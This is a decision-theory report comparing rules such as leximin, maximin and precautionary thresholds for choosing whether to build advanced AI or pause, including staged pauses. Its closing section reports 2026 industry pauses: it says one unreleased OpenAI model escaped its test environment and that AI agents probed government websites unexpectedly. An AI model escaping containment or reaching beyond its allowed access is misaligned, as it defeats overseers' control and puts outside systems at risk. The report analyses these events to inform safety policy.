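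*h* + (1 − *h*)*a*′ < *a*.

The 2022 forecasts give a rough idea of how far a ten-year pause would have to lower AI risk to be safer than building. Suppose, in favor of building, that AI under human control would immediately end every other hazard. Subtracting the experts' 3% for AI from their 6% for all causes leaves 3% for everything else up to 2100, or about 0.4% per decade. The pause is then safer if it lowers AI risk from 3% to below about 2.6%, a reduction of one eighth. The superforecasters' figures leave 0.62% for everything else, or 0.08% per decade, so the pause would have to lower AI risk from 0.38% to below about 0.3%, a reduction of one fifth.

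The two groups differ eightfold about the risk from AI, but the pause has to reduce that risk by a similar proportion on both sets of figures. The superforecasters' 0.38% also includes futures in which nobody builds the dangerous kind of AI. Their estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed that such systems would exist by 2070, and on that estimate the pause would need to cut the risk by only about a twentieth. If safety research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, ten years would be far more than enough. If the pause produced no progress on safety, it would fail the test on either set of figures. How much the pause would reduce the risk may therefore matter more than the exact level of risk today.

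### Knowing only an order or a range

Choosing by the lexical utility rule doesn't always require precise numbers. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne note that in some of Bartha and DesRoches's examples it is enough to know that one option could lead to catastrophe and the other could not. In the running table both options can be fatal, but the chooser still needs to know only whether state 2 is more likely than state 3. Someone sure that state 2 is more likely could choose pausing without knowing whether the probabilities were 20% and 10% or 0.02% and 0.01%. Maximizing expected utility would require the actual probabilities and the values of the surviving futures.

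Even ranking the probabilities can be hard. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* reports the view that under severe uncertainty people may be unable to compare likelihoods at all. Because building AI might avert several other hazards, the chooser also has to compare the risk from AI with the combined risk from those hazards, not with each one separately. Both groups in the 2022 tournament considered AI the most likely single cause of extinction, but the superforecasters' figures put it below the other hazards combined, at 0.38% against 0.62% over the period to 2100.

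If the chooser has a range for each option's risk and the ranges don't overlap, the option with the lower range is safer. If they do overlap, one option may still be clearly safer, because the same outlook often affects both estimates. In the 2022 forecasts, for example, the experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for AI, bioweapons and nuclear war. Suppose the risk of extinction is between 2% and 20% if humanity builds and between 1% and 10% if it pauses. If building is twice as risky as pausing on every set of estimates the chooser takes seriously, pausing is safer even though the ranges overlap.

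Sometimes the estimates disagree about which option is safer. A cautious chooser could then compare the highest estimated probability of catastrophe for each option, which in this example is 20% for building and 10% for pausing, and choose to pause. This rule applies maximin to probabilities instead of outcomes, so it depends heavily on the most alarming estimate for each option. If the chooser took seriously a single forecast that put the risk of pausing at 25%, the rule would favor building. For someone in complete ignorance, both ranges run from 0% to 100%, so building and pausing tie again.

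## What happens when catastrophes are nearly equal, vague or incomparable

Building and pausing tie in their worst outcomes only because the table gives every extinction a value of 0. But the causes of extinction differ. In state 1, an uncontrolled AI kills everyone if humanity builds, and the other hazard kills everyone if humanity pauses. Suppose that hazard is a pandemic. A virus that infects only humans would leave other animals alive, whereas an AI that covered the planet in factories might not. But the AI might create something of value, which the virus could not. Even someone who cares only about people may think one extinction is worse because the deaths are more painful.

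Leximin compares the second-worst outcomes only if the worst outcomes are exactly equal, so any difference between the worst outcomes decides the choice. The next table shows what happens if one kind of extinction is better than the other by 0.01. It includes the guarded pause, which is fatal only in state 1 because of its shelters.

| | Build, sorted | Pause, sorted | Guarded pause, sorted | Leximin's ranking |
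|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 0, 6, 6, 6 | Guarded pause, build, pause |
| Pandemic slightly less bad | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0.01, 0.01, 6, 6 | 0.01, 6, 6, 6 | Guarded pause, pause, build |
| AI slightly less bad | 0.01, 0.01, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 0, 6, 6, 6 | Build, guarded pause, pause |

In the last row, building ranks first even though it is fatal in two states and the guarded pause is fatal in only one. It would still rank first if surviving with AI were worth 0.02 instead of 10. Maximin also ranks building first. So does the protective criterion, which can't drop state 1 once the two extinctions there have different values. The lexical utility rule avoids the problem by classifying each outcome only as a catastrophe or not, but it requires probabilities.

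### Treating close values as equal

An obvious repair is to ignore small differences. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) describes a rule of this kind, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969 for options with several attributes. The chooser compares the options on the most important attribute first, and moves on to the next if the difference is no larger than some threshold. We can adapt this to leximin by treating the worst outcome as the most important attribute and the second-worst as the next.

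Suppose differences smaller than 1 count as ties, and take three options with two states each, on a separate scale from the running table's:

| | Worst | Second-worst |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 11 |
| Q | 9.4 | 12 |
| R | 8.8 | 13 |

The worst outcomes of P and Q are only 0.6 apart, so they count as tied, and Q wins on its second-worst outcome. R beats Q in the same way. But P's worst outcome is 1.2 better than R's, so P beats R. Each option loses to another, so none of the three is best. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because shrinking the gaps in proportion produces the same cycle. Treating nearly equal outcomes as tied also requires a scale on which gaps between outcomes are meaningful.

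Maximin with a tolerance has a milder problem. It ties P with Q and Q with R but ranks P above R, so its ties are intransitive, though its strict preferences never form a cycle. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) presents a similar theorem by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. It shows that ignoring small differences in one quantity makes only ties intransitive, while ignoring them in several at once can produce cycles of strict preference.

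Computer scientists have looked for better-behaved tolerances, partly because software often finds only an approximately best solution. In *Leximin Approximation*, Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) reject a definition that accepts any option whose sorted outcomes are all within 10% of the leximin winner's. In their example, the winner has outcomes (1, 2, 3) and another option has (0.9, 1000, 1000). The definition accepts (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), although a chooser willing to let the worst outcome fall to 0.9 could have had 1000 in both other places.

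In Hartman and colleagues' own definition, *y* beats *x* if, for some position *k*, *y*ₖ > *x*ₖ + *ε* and *y*ⱼ ≥ *x*ⱼ for every *j* < *k*, where *ε* is the tolerance. The full version also allows for errors in proportion to the outcomes. An option that is even slightly worse at an early position can't win at a later one. They prove that this relation never cycles, but it leaves some pairs unranked. With a tolerance of 1, P beats R, but the other two pairs among the three options above are unranked.

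In the last row of the earlier table, this definition no longer ranks building above the guarded pause, since a difference of 0.01 is too small to count. But it doesn't give the better ranking, with the guarded pause above building, because the guarded pause is still slightly worse at the first position.

Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, met similar difficulties when studying how to choose a committee that represents several groups. Exact leximin requires giving every group 0.01 if the alternative gives one group 0 and all the others 1. They wanted to avoid that result, but found that many natural ways of relaxing the rule either might leave no acceptable option or no longer guaranteed anything useful to the worst-off.

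### Fixed bands of badness

A chooser who wants a complete ranking without cycles can sort outcomes into fixed bands and apply leximin to the bands. This is ordinary leximin on a coarser scale, so it is transitive. If the bands start at whole numbers, the worst outcomes of P, Q and R fall into three different bands, so the ranking is P, Q, R. If the bands start halfway between whole numbers, 9.4 and 8.8 fall into the same band, from 8.5 to 9.5, so R moves ahead of Q because its second-worst outcome is better.

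The ranking therefore depends on where the bands' edges are. With edges at whole numbers, 9.01 and 9.99 count as equal but 9.99 and 10.01 do not. An option whose worst outcome rises from 9.99 to 10.01 moves above every option whose worst outcome stayed at 9.99, however good the other outcomes of those options are. Improvements too small to reach the next edge can also have no effect on the ranking. The chooser can fix that by using the exact values to break any remaining ties, which restores admissibility and keeps the ranking transitive.

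Extinction seems to be a natural boundary for a band. If one band holds every future in which nobody survives, building and pausing tie again, and the guarded pause ranks above both. Stefánsson suggests that a climatic tipping point or the collapse of an ecosystem may be similarly all-or-nothing. He also mentions the objection that extinction is a matter of degree, because what matters may be how many people ever live. On that view, a few hundred scattered survivors who leave no descendants would be very close to extinction. The 2022 forecasting tournament used a threshold of 5,000 survivors, which is practical for scoring forecasts but hardly marks a difference in kind.

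Lower-ranking catastrophes are harder to distinguish from the outcomes ranked next to them. For example, power can become more concentrated in small steps, and no particular step turns a government into a dictatorship.

### Stefánsson's trilemma: the intensive-care threshold

Stefánsson argues that any sharp line between catastrophes and lesser harms creates problems, and that making the line vague just replaces those problems with different ones. He is criticizing the lexical utility rule, but the version of his argument about gradual harms applies equally to leximin with bands.

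Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to lock down early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose, to add a number to the example, that the government counts 10,000 extra patients needing intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and the government is about to accept that number for the sake of the economy. Then an expert known for being contrary arrives late and predicts 10,000. Everyone considers him the least reliable expert there, but he might be right. Under the lexical rule, no economic gain, however large, can now justify avoiding a lockdown.

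This gives one additional patient extreme importance. A defender might reply that hospitals have exactly 9,999 intensive-care places, so the 10,000th patient would force doctors to ration care. Stefánsson answers that only one patient would go without, and that each patient's average chance of going without would be 1 in 10,000. That is worse, but not so much worse that no benefit could make up for it.

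Suppose "catastrophe" is vague, like "bald", so that one more patient never turns an acceptable number into a catastrophe. Now take a series of policies in which each allows one more patient than the last and brings enough extra economic gain to compensate. The government should prefer each policy to the one before it. But a long enough series ends with a number of patients that is clearly catastrophic, which no economic gain can outweigh. The government should therefore prefer the first policy to the last, so its preferences form a cycle.

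Even if there is no fact, somewhere in the series, about which of two neighboring policies is better, the government still has to choose between them. If it may choose either, it can keep moving along the series and complete the cycle. If it may choose neither, it cannot act. If there is no fact about what it may choose, the question of what to do comes up again.

The trilemma is that either tiny differences have extreme effects, choices can go in a circle, or no available choice is permissible. Exact leximin avoids the last two problems because it has a complete ranking and no vague line. But under exact leximin, tiny differences have extreme effects all along the scale, whereas under a rule with a single threshold they do so only at that threshold.

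### The same trilemma with a negligible-risk threshold

A second version of the trilemma concerns probability, so it applies even if extinction is truly binary. A defender of the lexical utility rule can allow CERN's collider experiment by adding a *de minimis* threshold, below which a risk is small enough to ignore.

Suppose that after Otto Rössler, a German biochemist, objected to the experiment, CERN's estimate of the risk had been just below the threshold. If a second professor had agreed with him, that could have raised the estimate above the threshold. CERN would then have had to abandon the experiment regardless of its benefits, even though the estimate had barely changed.

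A vague threshold for negligible risk leads to another series of small steps. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a higher national income in exchange for a clearly negligible risk of extinction. The government accepts. God then offers still more money for a tiny additional risk, and the government prefers that too. If it keeps preferring each new offer, it eventually accepts a risk that is clearly not negligible, and it should then prefer the first offer. To avoid this cycle, it must either let a tiny difference in risk be decisive somewhere in the series or reach a pair of offers between which it may not choose.

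Stefánsson also considers the reply that every option could end in extinction, so a small risk rules nothing out. This is the situation in the running table, but the reply doesn't help, because the lexical rule then favors the option with the lower risk, even if the difference is one in a trillion. If the chooser also ignores negligible differences in risk, the same series of offers can be built from those differences.

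This version of the trilemma doesn't apply directly to leximin, which uses no probabilities. But a leximin chooser must still decide which possibilities are credible enough to count as states. If the standard for this is precise, a tiny difference in credibility can add or remove a fatal state and reverse the ranking, while a vague standard may leave it unclear which states belong in the table.

### The practical defense

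Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend lexical rules largely as practical tools that may lead to better decisions even if they are only approximately right. Stefánsson reports that Bartha and DesRoches add that such rules are easier to compute and that they describe how people reason about precautions.

Stefánsson's examples assume that experts can predict the exact number of patients and that governments can choose between policies whose outcomes differ by a single patient. He admits that neither assumption is realistic. He adds that if lexical rules do describe precautionary reasoning accurately, the trilemma may be a drawback of precaution itself.

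The practical defense works best when one option is plainly more dangerous than the other, because a rough rule will then usually pick the safer one. It is weaker for the choice between building and pausing, because approximations are least reliable when differences are slight, and here the verdict may depend on a slight difference between two kinds of extinction or between two small probabilities.

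### Outcomes that have no order

Two nearly equal catastrophes can still be ranked, even if the difference is hard to detect, but two extinctions might have no ranking at all. Ruth Chang's "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) discusses a test for this. Suppose someone judges that extinction by AI is neither better nor worse than extinction by pandemic. If the two were equally bad, a small improvement in one would make it better than the other, so the same pandemic with better pain relief for the dying would be better than extinction by AI. If it still doesn't seem better, the original two were not equally bad.

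Such a result may arise because the person doesn't know which extinction is worse, because "worse" is too vague to settle the matter, or because the outcomes can't be compared. Chang argues that some pairs stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and making one slightly more creative wouldn't change that. Yet we can surely compare Mozart with a hopeless painter. A series of small improvements leads from that painter to Michelangelo, and Chang doubts that any one of them could make a comparison with Mozart impossible. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

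Leximin can't sort outcomes that have no order, whatever the reason. Treating them as equal brings back the cycle. Let V be extinction by virus, V⁺ the same extinction with better pain relief, and A extinction by AI. Three options, (V⁺, 6), (A, 7) and (V, 8), each list the outcomes in two states. If A counts as equal to both V and V⁺, the second outcome decides, so (A, 7) beats (V⁺, 6) and (V, 8) beats (A, 7). But (V⁺, 6) beats (V, 8), because V⁺ is better than V.

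A safer method is to apply leximin to every reasonable ordering of the outcomes and permit any option that ranks first under at least one ordering. Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) discusses choices of this form. With such choices, the order in which the chooser considers the options doesn't affect which ones end up acceptable.

The rows of the earlier table show the three possible orderings of the two extinctions. The guarded pause ranks first in two of them and building ranks first in the third, so the chooser may take either. The ordinary pause is ruled out because the guarded pause ranks above it in all three. If the guarded pause were unavailable, both building and the ordinary pause would be permissible.

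Martin Peterson, a critic of the precautionary principle, has tentatively suggested a different rule. If two options are incomparable and one is permissible, the other is permissible too. Stewart gives an abstract example in which the two approaches conflict, and they also conflict in the running case. Building is permissible, and it is incomparable with the ordinary pause because their order changes from row to row. Peterson's rule would therefore permit the ordinary pause even when the guarded pause is available, which is hard to defend because the guarded pause is better in state 3 and never worse.

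### Peterson's impossibility result

Peterson's main argument is that precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He proved two theorems to this effect in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), and Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, summarizes the result. No ranking of options can meet all of these conditions:

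- **Precaution:** if one option is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, the chooser prefers the other.
- **Dominance:** the ranking satisfies admissibility.
- **Total order:** the ranking is complete and transitive.
- **Archimedes:** if a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

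For example, making a fever more likely and a headache less likely is a change for the worse, but a lower chance of death could compensate for it. The 2006 paper also includes a weaker form of precaution, which applies only if the fatal outcomes are more than negligibly likely and their likelihoods differ by enough.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates the Archimedean condition with two gambles. The first has a 25% chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. The second changes those chances to 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. Both have an expected gain of 0, so someone who accepts trade-offs can regard them as equally good. But if only the loss of 10 is fatal, precaution requires preferring the second gamble, which makes that loss less likely.

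Peterson concludes that the precautionary principle should guide beliefs instead of decisions. People who assess risks should prefer false alarms to missed dangers, but should then choose by ordinary standards.

Boyer-Kassem raises three objections. One is that the theorem assumes the chooser can list the possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when nobody can. For instance, before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, nobody would have listed that outcome.

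He also objects that the Archimedean condition assumes ordinary benefits can compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe, which advocates of precaution deny. More generally, he doubts that a fair method would always let economic gains in one place make up for deaths in another.

His remaining objection is that Peterson's version of precaution depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a team must repair a leak at a nuclear plant. To add numbers, suppose one method would kill the team in a single state with a probability of 20%, and the other would kill them in five states, each with a probability of 10%. Peterson's condition favors the second method, although its total risk is 50%. Merging the five states into one reverses the ranking, much as splitting a state can reverse a leximin ranking.

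In a later reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) argues that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. This seems right. Someone who rejects the Archimedean condition can accept precaution without contradiction, though they must defend the extreme verdicts that follow.

### Stewart's generalization

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's theorem to outcomes that can't be compared. Stewart extends it by describing which of the available options are acceptable, without assuming that the chooser can rank all options or compare all likelihoods.

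The generalization of Peterson's stronger theorem no longer requires dominance or total order. One condition prohibits an option whenever it is sufficiently more likely than its rival to end in catastrophe, provided that neither catastrophe is preferable to the other and neither has a negligible probability. The other condition requires only one or more exceptions, pairs of options in which the more dangerous one is still acceptable. The two conditions contradict each other, and the proof takes only a few lines.

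The result answers the complaint that Peterson's theorem depends on comparing everything with everything. It also supports Boyer-Kassem's reading, because the remaining disagreement is directly about whether anything can ever justify a greater risk of catastrophe. Stewart's version has the advantage of showing that an advocate of strict precaution must deny that there is even one case where a greater risk is justified.

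Stewart's other theorem concerns a cruder form of precaution, which treats two options as equally acceptable whenever they are equally likely to lead to catastrophe. Suppose two options each have a 30% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dictatorship, while the second has a 10% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of dictatorship. The crude principle permits both, but anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept only the second. Stewart acknowledges that an advocate of precaution can avoid this problem by letting other considerations break such ties.

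Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second, the reverse of the lexical utility rule's order. The chooser keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one credible set of probabilities, then picks the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the chance of the other hazard is 5% and the chance that people cannot control AI is either 10% or 50%. The expected value of building is then 9 or 5, while that of pausing is 5.7 on both estimates. Each option is best on one estimate, so the first step keeps both and the second selects pausing.

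None of these impossibility theorems applies to leximin under complete ignorance, because they all require the chooser to judge some outcomes more likely than others. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) says his own related results have the same limit. But the conflict with trade-offs affects the probabilistic version of leximin, because anyone who follows that version must deny that a better future could ever justify even a slightly greater chance of extinction.

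## Whether leximin stays consistent when a pause is decided in stages

People who pause today can study whether AI can be controlled and decide again when they know more, though this report has so far treated a pause as giving up advanced AI for good. A rule for such choices should not recommend a plan and then, partway through, rank one of the plan's steps below an alternative.

### Pause, learn, then decide

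Decision theorists draw a choice made in stages as a tree. At some forks the chooser picks a branch, and at others the chooser learns which branch is the actual one. Each path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies which branch to pick at every fork where the chooser decides.

Suppose that research during a pause will show for certain whether people can control AI. It will finish before the other hazard could strike, so AI built afterwards can still avert that hazard in state 3. Waiting has costs, such as deaths that earlier medicine would have prevented, so survival with AI is now worth 9 instead of 10. The chooser has five plans, listed here in leximin's order:

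| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then build only if AI can be controlled | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0, 6, 9, 9 |
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 10, 10 |
| Pause, then build whatever the finding | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0, 0, 9, 9 |
| Pause for good | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 6, 6 |
| Pause, then build only if AI cannot be controlled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 6 |

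The first plan, which we can call the staged plan, wins because it is fatal only in state 1. It does better than a permanent pause in states 3 and 4 and equally well elsewhere, so anyone who accepts admissibility must prefer it to a permanent pause. Compared with building now, it does slightly worse in states 3 and 4 but saves humanity in state 2. The protective criterion also ranks the staged plan above both alternatives, so splitting the states cannot reverse either preference.

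Leximin's ranking here depends on whether the research finishes in time, not on how much is lost by waiting. The staged plan would still come first if the delay reduced the 9s to 1. But if the hazard in state 3 struck before the research finished, the staged plan would give (0, 6, 0, 9), and leximin would rank building now first.

### Planning backward

A chooser can start with the last decisions and find the best plan without listing every plan. If AI turns out to be uncontrollable, only states 1 and 2 remain. Building then gives (0, 0) and continuing the pause gives (0, 6), so the chooser would continue. If AI turns out to be controllable, states 3 and 4 remain. Building then gives (9, 9) and continuing the pause gives (0, 6), so the chooser would build. These two choices make up the staged plan, which the chooser then compares with building now. This method saves more work in larger trees.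 If the research could have ten results, there would be 1,024 ways to continue after a pause, but the chooser would need only ten comparisons to find the best.

The shortcut can go wrong if the steps that rank highest later don't form a plan that ranks highest at the start. Dubois, Guillaume and Rico (2023) list three assumptions behind it. Dynamic consistency means that when the chooser reaches a later decision, the best step is still the one in the best plan. Consequentialism means that the best step depends only on what can still happen. Tree reduction means that a gamble in several steps is equivalent to a single gamble with the same final probabilities.

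Leximin is dynamically consistent as long as the list of states stays the same, because it is separable. Suppose a plan includes step *x* after some finding, but step *y* is better in the states that remain. Replacing *x* with *y* changes nothing in the states the finding has ruled out. By separability, the new plan is better overall, so the original plan was not the best one.

Maximin violates separability, and it ties all five plans because each is fatal in state 1. One of these plans is to pause for good, even after research has shown that AI can be controlled. At that point the worst outcome is 9 for building and 0 for pausing, so maximin favors building. A maximin chooser can therefore start on a plan tied for best and later find that the plan's next step ranks below the alternative. But maximin never reverses a strict preference in this way, and a maximin chooser who plans backward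 will still find one of the best plans.

Under some decision rules, planning backward can miss the best plan. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012) study a family of such rules in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*. They prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which in practice usually means that the work soon becomes unmanageable as the tree grows.

### Research on staged choices without probabilities

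Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, applied a related test to rules for choosing under complete ignorance. The test requires an option to have the same value whether the chooser evaluates it all at once or step by step. The Hurwicz criterion fails this test. Suppose an option gives 0 in one state and 10 in two others, and the chooser values options halfway between their worst and best outcomes. Evaluated all at once, the option is worth 5. But suppose the chooser will first learn whether the third state is the actual one. The option is then worth 10 if it is and 5 if it isn't, so its value evaluated step by step is halfway between those, or 7.5.

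Giang proves that a continuous rule based on best and worst outcomes stays consistent only if it values options against a threshold the chooser picks. An option is worth its best outcome if all its outcomes are below the threshold, its worst outcome if all are above it, and exactly the threshold otherwise. Maximin and maximax are the two extreme cases. With a threshold of 5, all five plans in the table are worth 5. The theorem doesn't cover leximin because leximin isn't continuous, so a chooser who wants both consistency and a way to break this tie has a reason to give up continuity.

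Computer scientists have studied the same question with possibility theory, which grades each event from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). Unlike probabilities, these grades don't have to add up to 1, and complete ignorance means giving every state a 1. *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making* (Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang, 1998) adapted backward planning to this setting. The cautious criterion in this research scores each branch of a plan as the larger of its outcome's value and 1 minus the branch's possibility. The plan's value is its lowest branch score. In complete ignorance, 1 minus the possibility is always 0, so the criterion is the same as maximin.

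Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016), in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, show how this criterion can fail to separate plans that clearly differ. A startup owner who is rich but unknown must choose in each period between investing and advertising. Advertising in both periods gives at least 0.5 on every branch. Advertising first and then investing if the owner is still unknown could end in 0.3, but that branch has a possibility of only 0.2, so it counts as 0.8, and both plans are worth 0.5. The paper calls this the "drowning effect". In the running table, state 1 has the same effect on maximin.

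Their remedy is to sort a plan's branches from worst to best and compare the lists as leximin does. They prove that the resulting ranking is complete and transitive, that it keeps every strict preference of the cautious criterion, and that improving any later part of a plan always improves the whole plan. But they have to give up tree reduction, because reducing a plan to a single gamble merges branches that have the same outcome, which under complete ignorance would leave only the set of distinct outcomes.

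Unlike maximin, set-based leximin can reverse a strict preference, because it considers only the set of possible outcomes. At the start it ranks building regardless of what research shows, {0, 9}, above the staged plan, {0, 6, 9}. If research then shows that people cannot control AI, it ranks continuing the pause, {0, 6}, above building, {0}.

Comparing branches instead of states has a drawback because plans can have different numbers of branches. Ben Amor and colleagues fill out the shorter list with the best possible value. Suppose the tree leaves out the other hazard wherever it makes no difference. Building now then has two branches, (0, 10), and the staged plan has three, (0, 6, 9). Building now wins because its second entry is 10 and the staged plan's is 6. With one branch for each of the four states, the staged plan wins. Its advantage therefore holds however the states are split only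 if both plans use the same list of states.

Comparing every branch can also be slow, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the same situations recur. Ben Amor and colleagues therefore propose a faster version that keeps only a fixed number of the worst branches. It may miss the leximin winner but never does worse than the cautious criterion.

In *Sequential Decision-Making Under Uncertainty Using Hybrid Probability-Possibility Functions*, Dubois, Fargier and colleagues keep all three assumptions by combining two rules. The chooser uses expected utility for highly likely states and an optimistic or pessimistic criterion for unlikely ones. This may suit someone with good evidence about ordinary outcomes and little about catastrophes, but a chooser in complete ignorance can't tell which states are likely.

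### New distinctions during the pause

Research may be less conclusive than assumed in the staged plan, and may show only that exactly one of the two dangers is real. Investigators might narrow the source of a failed attempt to release a lethal virus to either an AI system that had escaped control or a terrorist group that will try again. This would leave states 2 and 3. Ignoring the small loss from delay, building gives (0, 10) and pausing gives (6, 0), so leximin favors building. A plan made at the start would therefore be to build after this finding.

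During the pause, however, researchers also begin to distinguish two ways of losing control, so the chooser splits state 2 in two. Building now gives (0, 0, 10) and pausing gives (6, 6, 0). Leximin therefore favors pausing, and the chooser abandons the plan even though the research has not changed any outcome or ruled out another state.

This doesn't contradict the proof of consistency, which assumed a fixed list of states. If the chooser had split state 2 at the start, they would have planned to keep pausing after this finding. But nobody can list distinctions that researchers have yet to discover. A pause for AI safety research will probably reveal more new ways of losing control than new kinds of pandemic. Leximin would then tend to prolong the pause even if none of the findings made loss of control more likely.

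The protective criterion ties building and pausing both before and after the split, so it is consistent here but gives no guidance. A conclusive result avoids the problem, because once people know whether they can control AI, one of the two remaining steps is at least as good as the other in every state that is left, however finely the chooser divides those states.

### Judging each step separately

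A chooser can also reach the wrong plan by considering one step at a time. If pausing is treated as the final decision, its sorted outcomes are (0, 0, 6, 6), and it loses to building now. Someone who ignores the second decision will build at once, although the best of the five plans begins with a pause.

Two measures can also be worth taking together even if neither is worth taking alone. Suppose that without either measure the outcome is 5 in both of two states. The first measure alone gives (8, 4), the second alone gives (4, 8), and both together give (7, 7). Leximin rejects each measure on its own because it lowers the worst outcome from 5 to 4, even though taking both would be better than taking neither in both states.

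Stefánsson finds a similar conflict for precautionary rules that use likelihoods. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* considers a rule that allows catastrophic risk to be traded off against ordinary benefits only when the risk is below some threshold. Such a rule can permit every part of a policy but not the whole policy. For example, a regulator might approve each of several farm chemicals because each one's risk is below the threshold, although their combined risk is above it. This can happen even if the chemicals don't interact.

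He compares this to choosing between living in Boston and Miami. Someone who prefers Boston in every season should prefer it for the whole year, provided spending one season there doesn't change what the others are like. The threshold rule violates this plausible principle. To avoid the conflict, the regulator would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever submit in a single decision, which Stefánsson calls obviously infeasible.

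AI development raises the same problem, since companies train one model after another. Suppose the threshold is a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each of four training runs has an independent risk of 0.3%. Each run falls below the threshold, but the combined risk is about 1.2%. A developer could avoid this by setting one limit for the whole series and subtracting each run's risk from it, but would need at least rough probabilities to do so.

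Ignoring small differences between outcomes has a similar effect. In the earlier cycle of P, Q and R, a chooser who can replace P with Q this year and Q with R next year ends up with R, even though they would choose P over R directly. Grouping outcomes into fixed bands avoids this.

### Commitment and resolute choice

Giang quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen's description of dynamic consistency as "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". When a rule doesn't provide this consistency, the chooser can still secure it through commitment or through what McClennen called resolute choice. Commitment means making it hard or impossible to depart from the plan. For example, a law or treaty could state in advance which findings would end a pause. A resolute chooser carries out the plan because it was the best one at the start, even if another step now ranks higher. This gives up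 consequentialism, because the choice now depends on an earlier decision as well as on what can still happen.

Someone who follows leximin needs to protect the list of states. A resolute chooser could do this by keeping the original list and changing plans only if a finding ruled out a state or changed an outcome. A new distinction between two ways of losing control would then make no difference. This restores consistency, but the original list is still as arbitrary as before.

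It may also be hard to tell when a discovery is only a new distinction. Finding another way to lose control of AI usually gives people some reason to think losing control is more likely than they had supposed. They would be unwise to ignore that reason just to stay consistent, but ordinary leximin cannot take it into account.

Conditions for ending a pause may also need a deadline. Suppose the research is inconclusive after a year, and the researchers expect an answer in one more. Building now gives (0, 0, 9, 9) and waiting for the answer would give (0, 6, 8, 8), so leximin ranks waiting higher. It will do so again the next year if the researchers still expect an answer soon. If the answer never comes, humanity will have paused for good, which leximin ranked below building at the start. This can happen even if each decision was right given what the researchers expected, because their expectations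 were wrong every time. A deadline would end the repeated waiting, but humanity would then have to decide without an answer. It would also guard against the outcome Bostrom worries about, that a temporary moratorium might become permanent.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their most advanced models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused training again in September after its AI agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After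 Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger containment with which training resumed.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes a law that would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

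Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

| Pause or proposal | Length | What resuming depends on |
|---|---|---|
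| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | Better security, closer monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Containment that keeps models in training off the internet |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | Better protection against theft of the model, and better alignment |
| Amodei's proposed law | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model | The end of the waiting period |
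| AI Futures Project | Many years, if China agrees | Failed negotiations and a China determined to race |

The companies' conditions concern safeguards for the next models, which a company can hope to complete within weeks, whereas under the staged plan people wait to learn whether they can control advanced AI at all. The companies also judge for themselves whether they have met their conditions, so competition may tempt them to be lenient.

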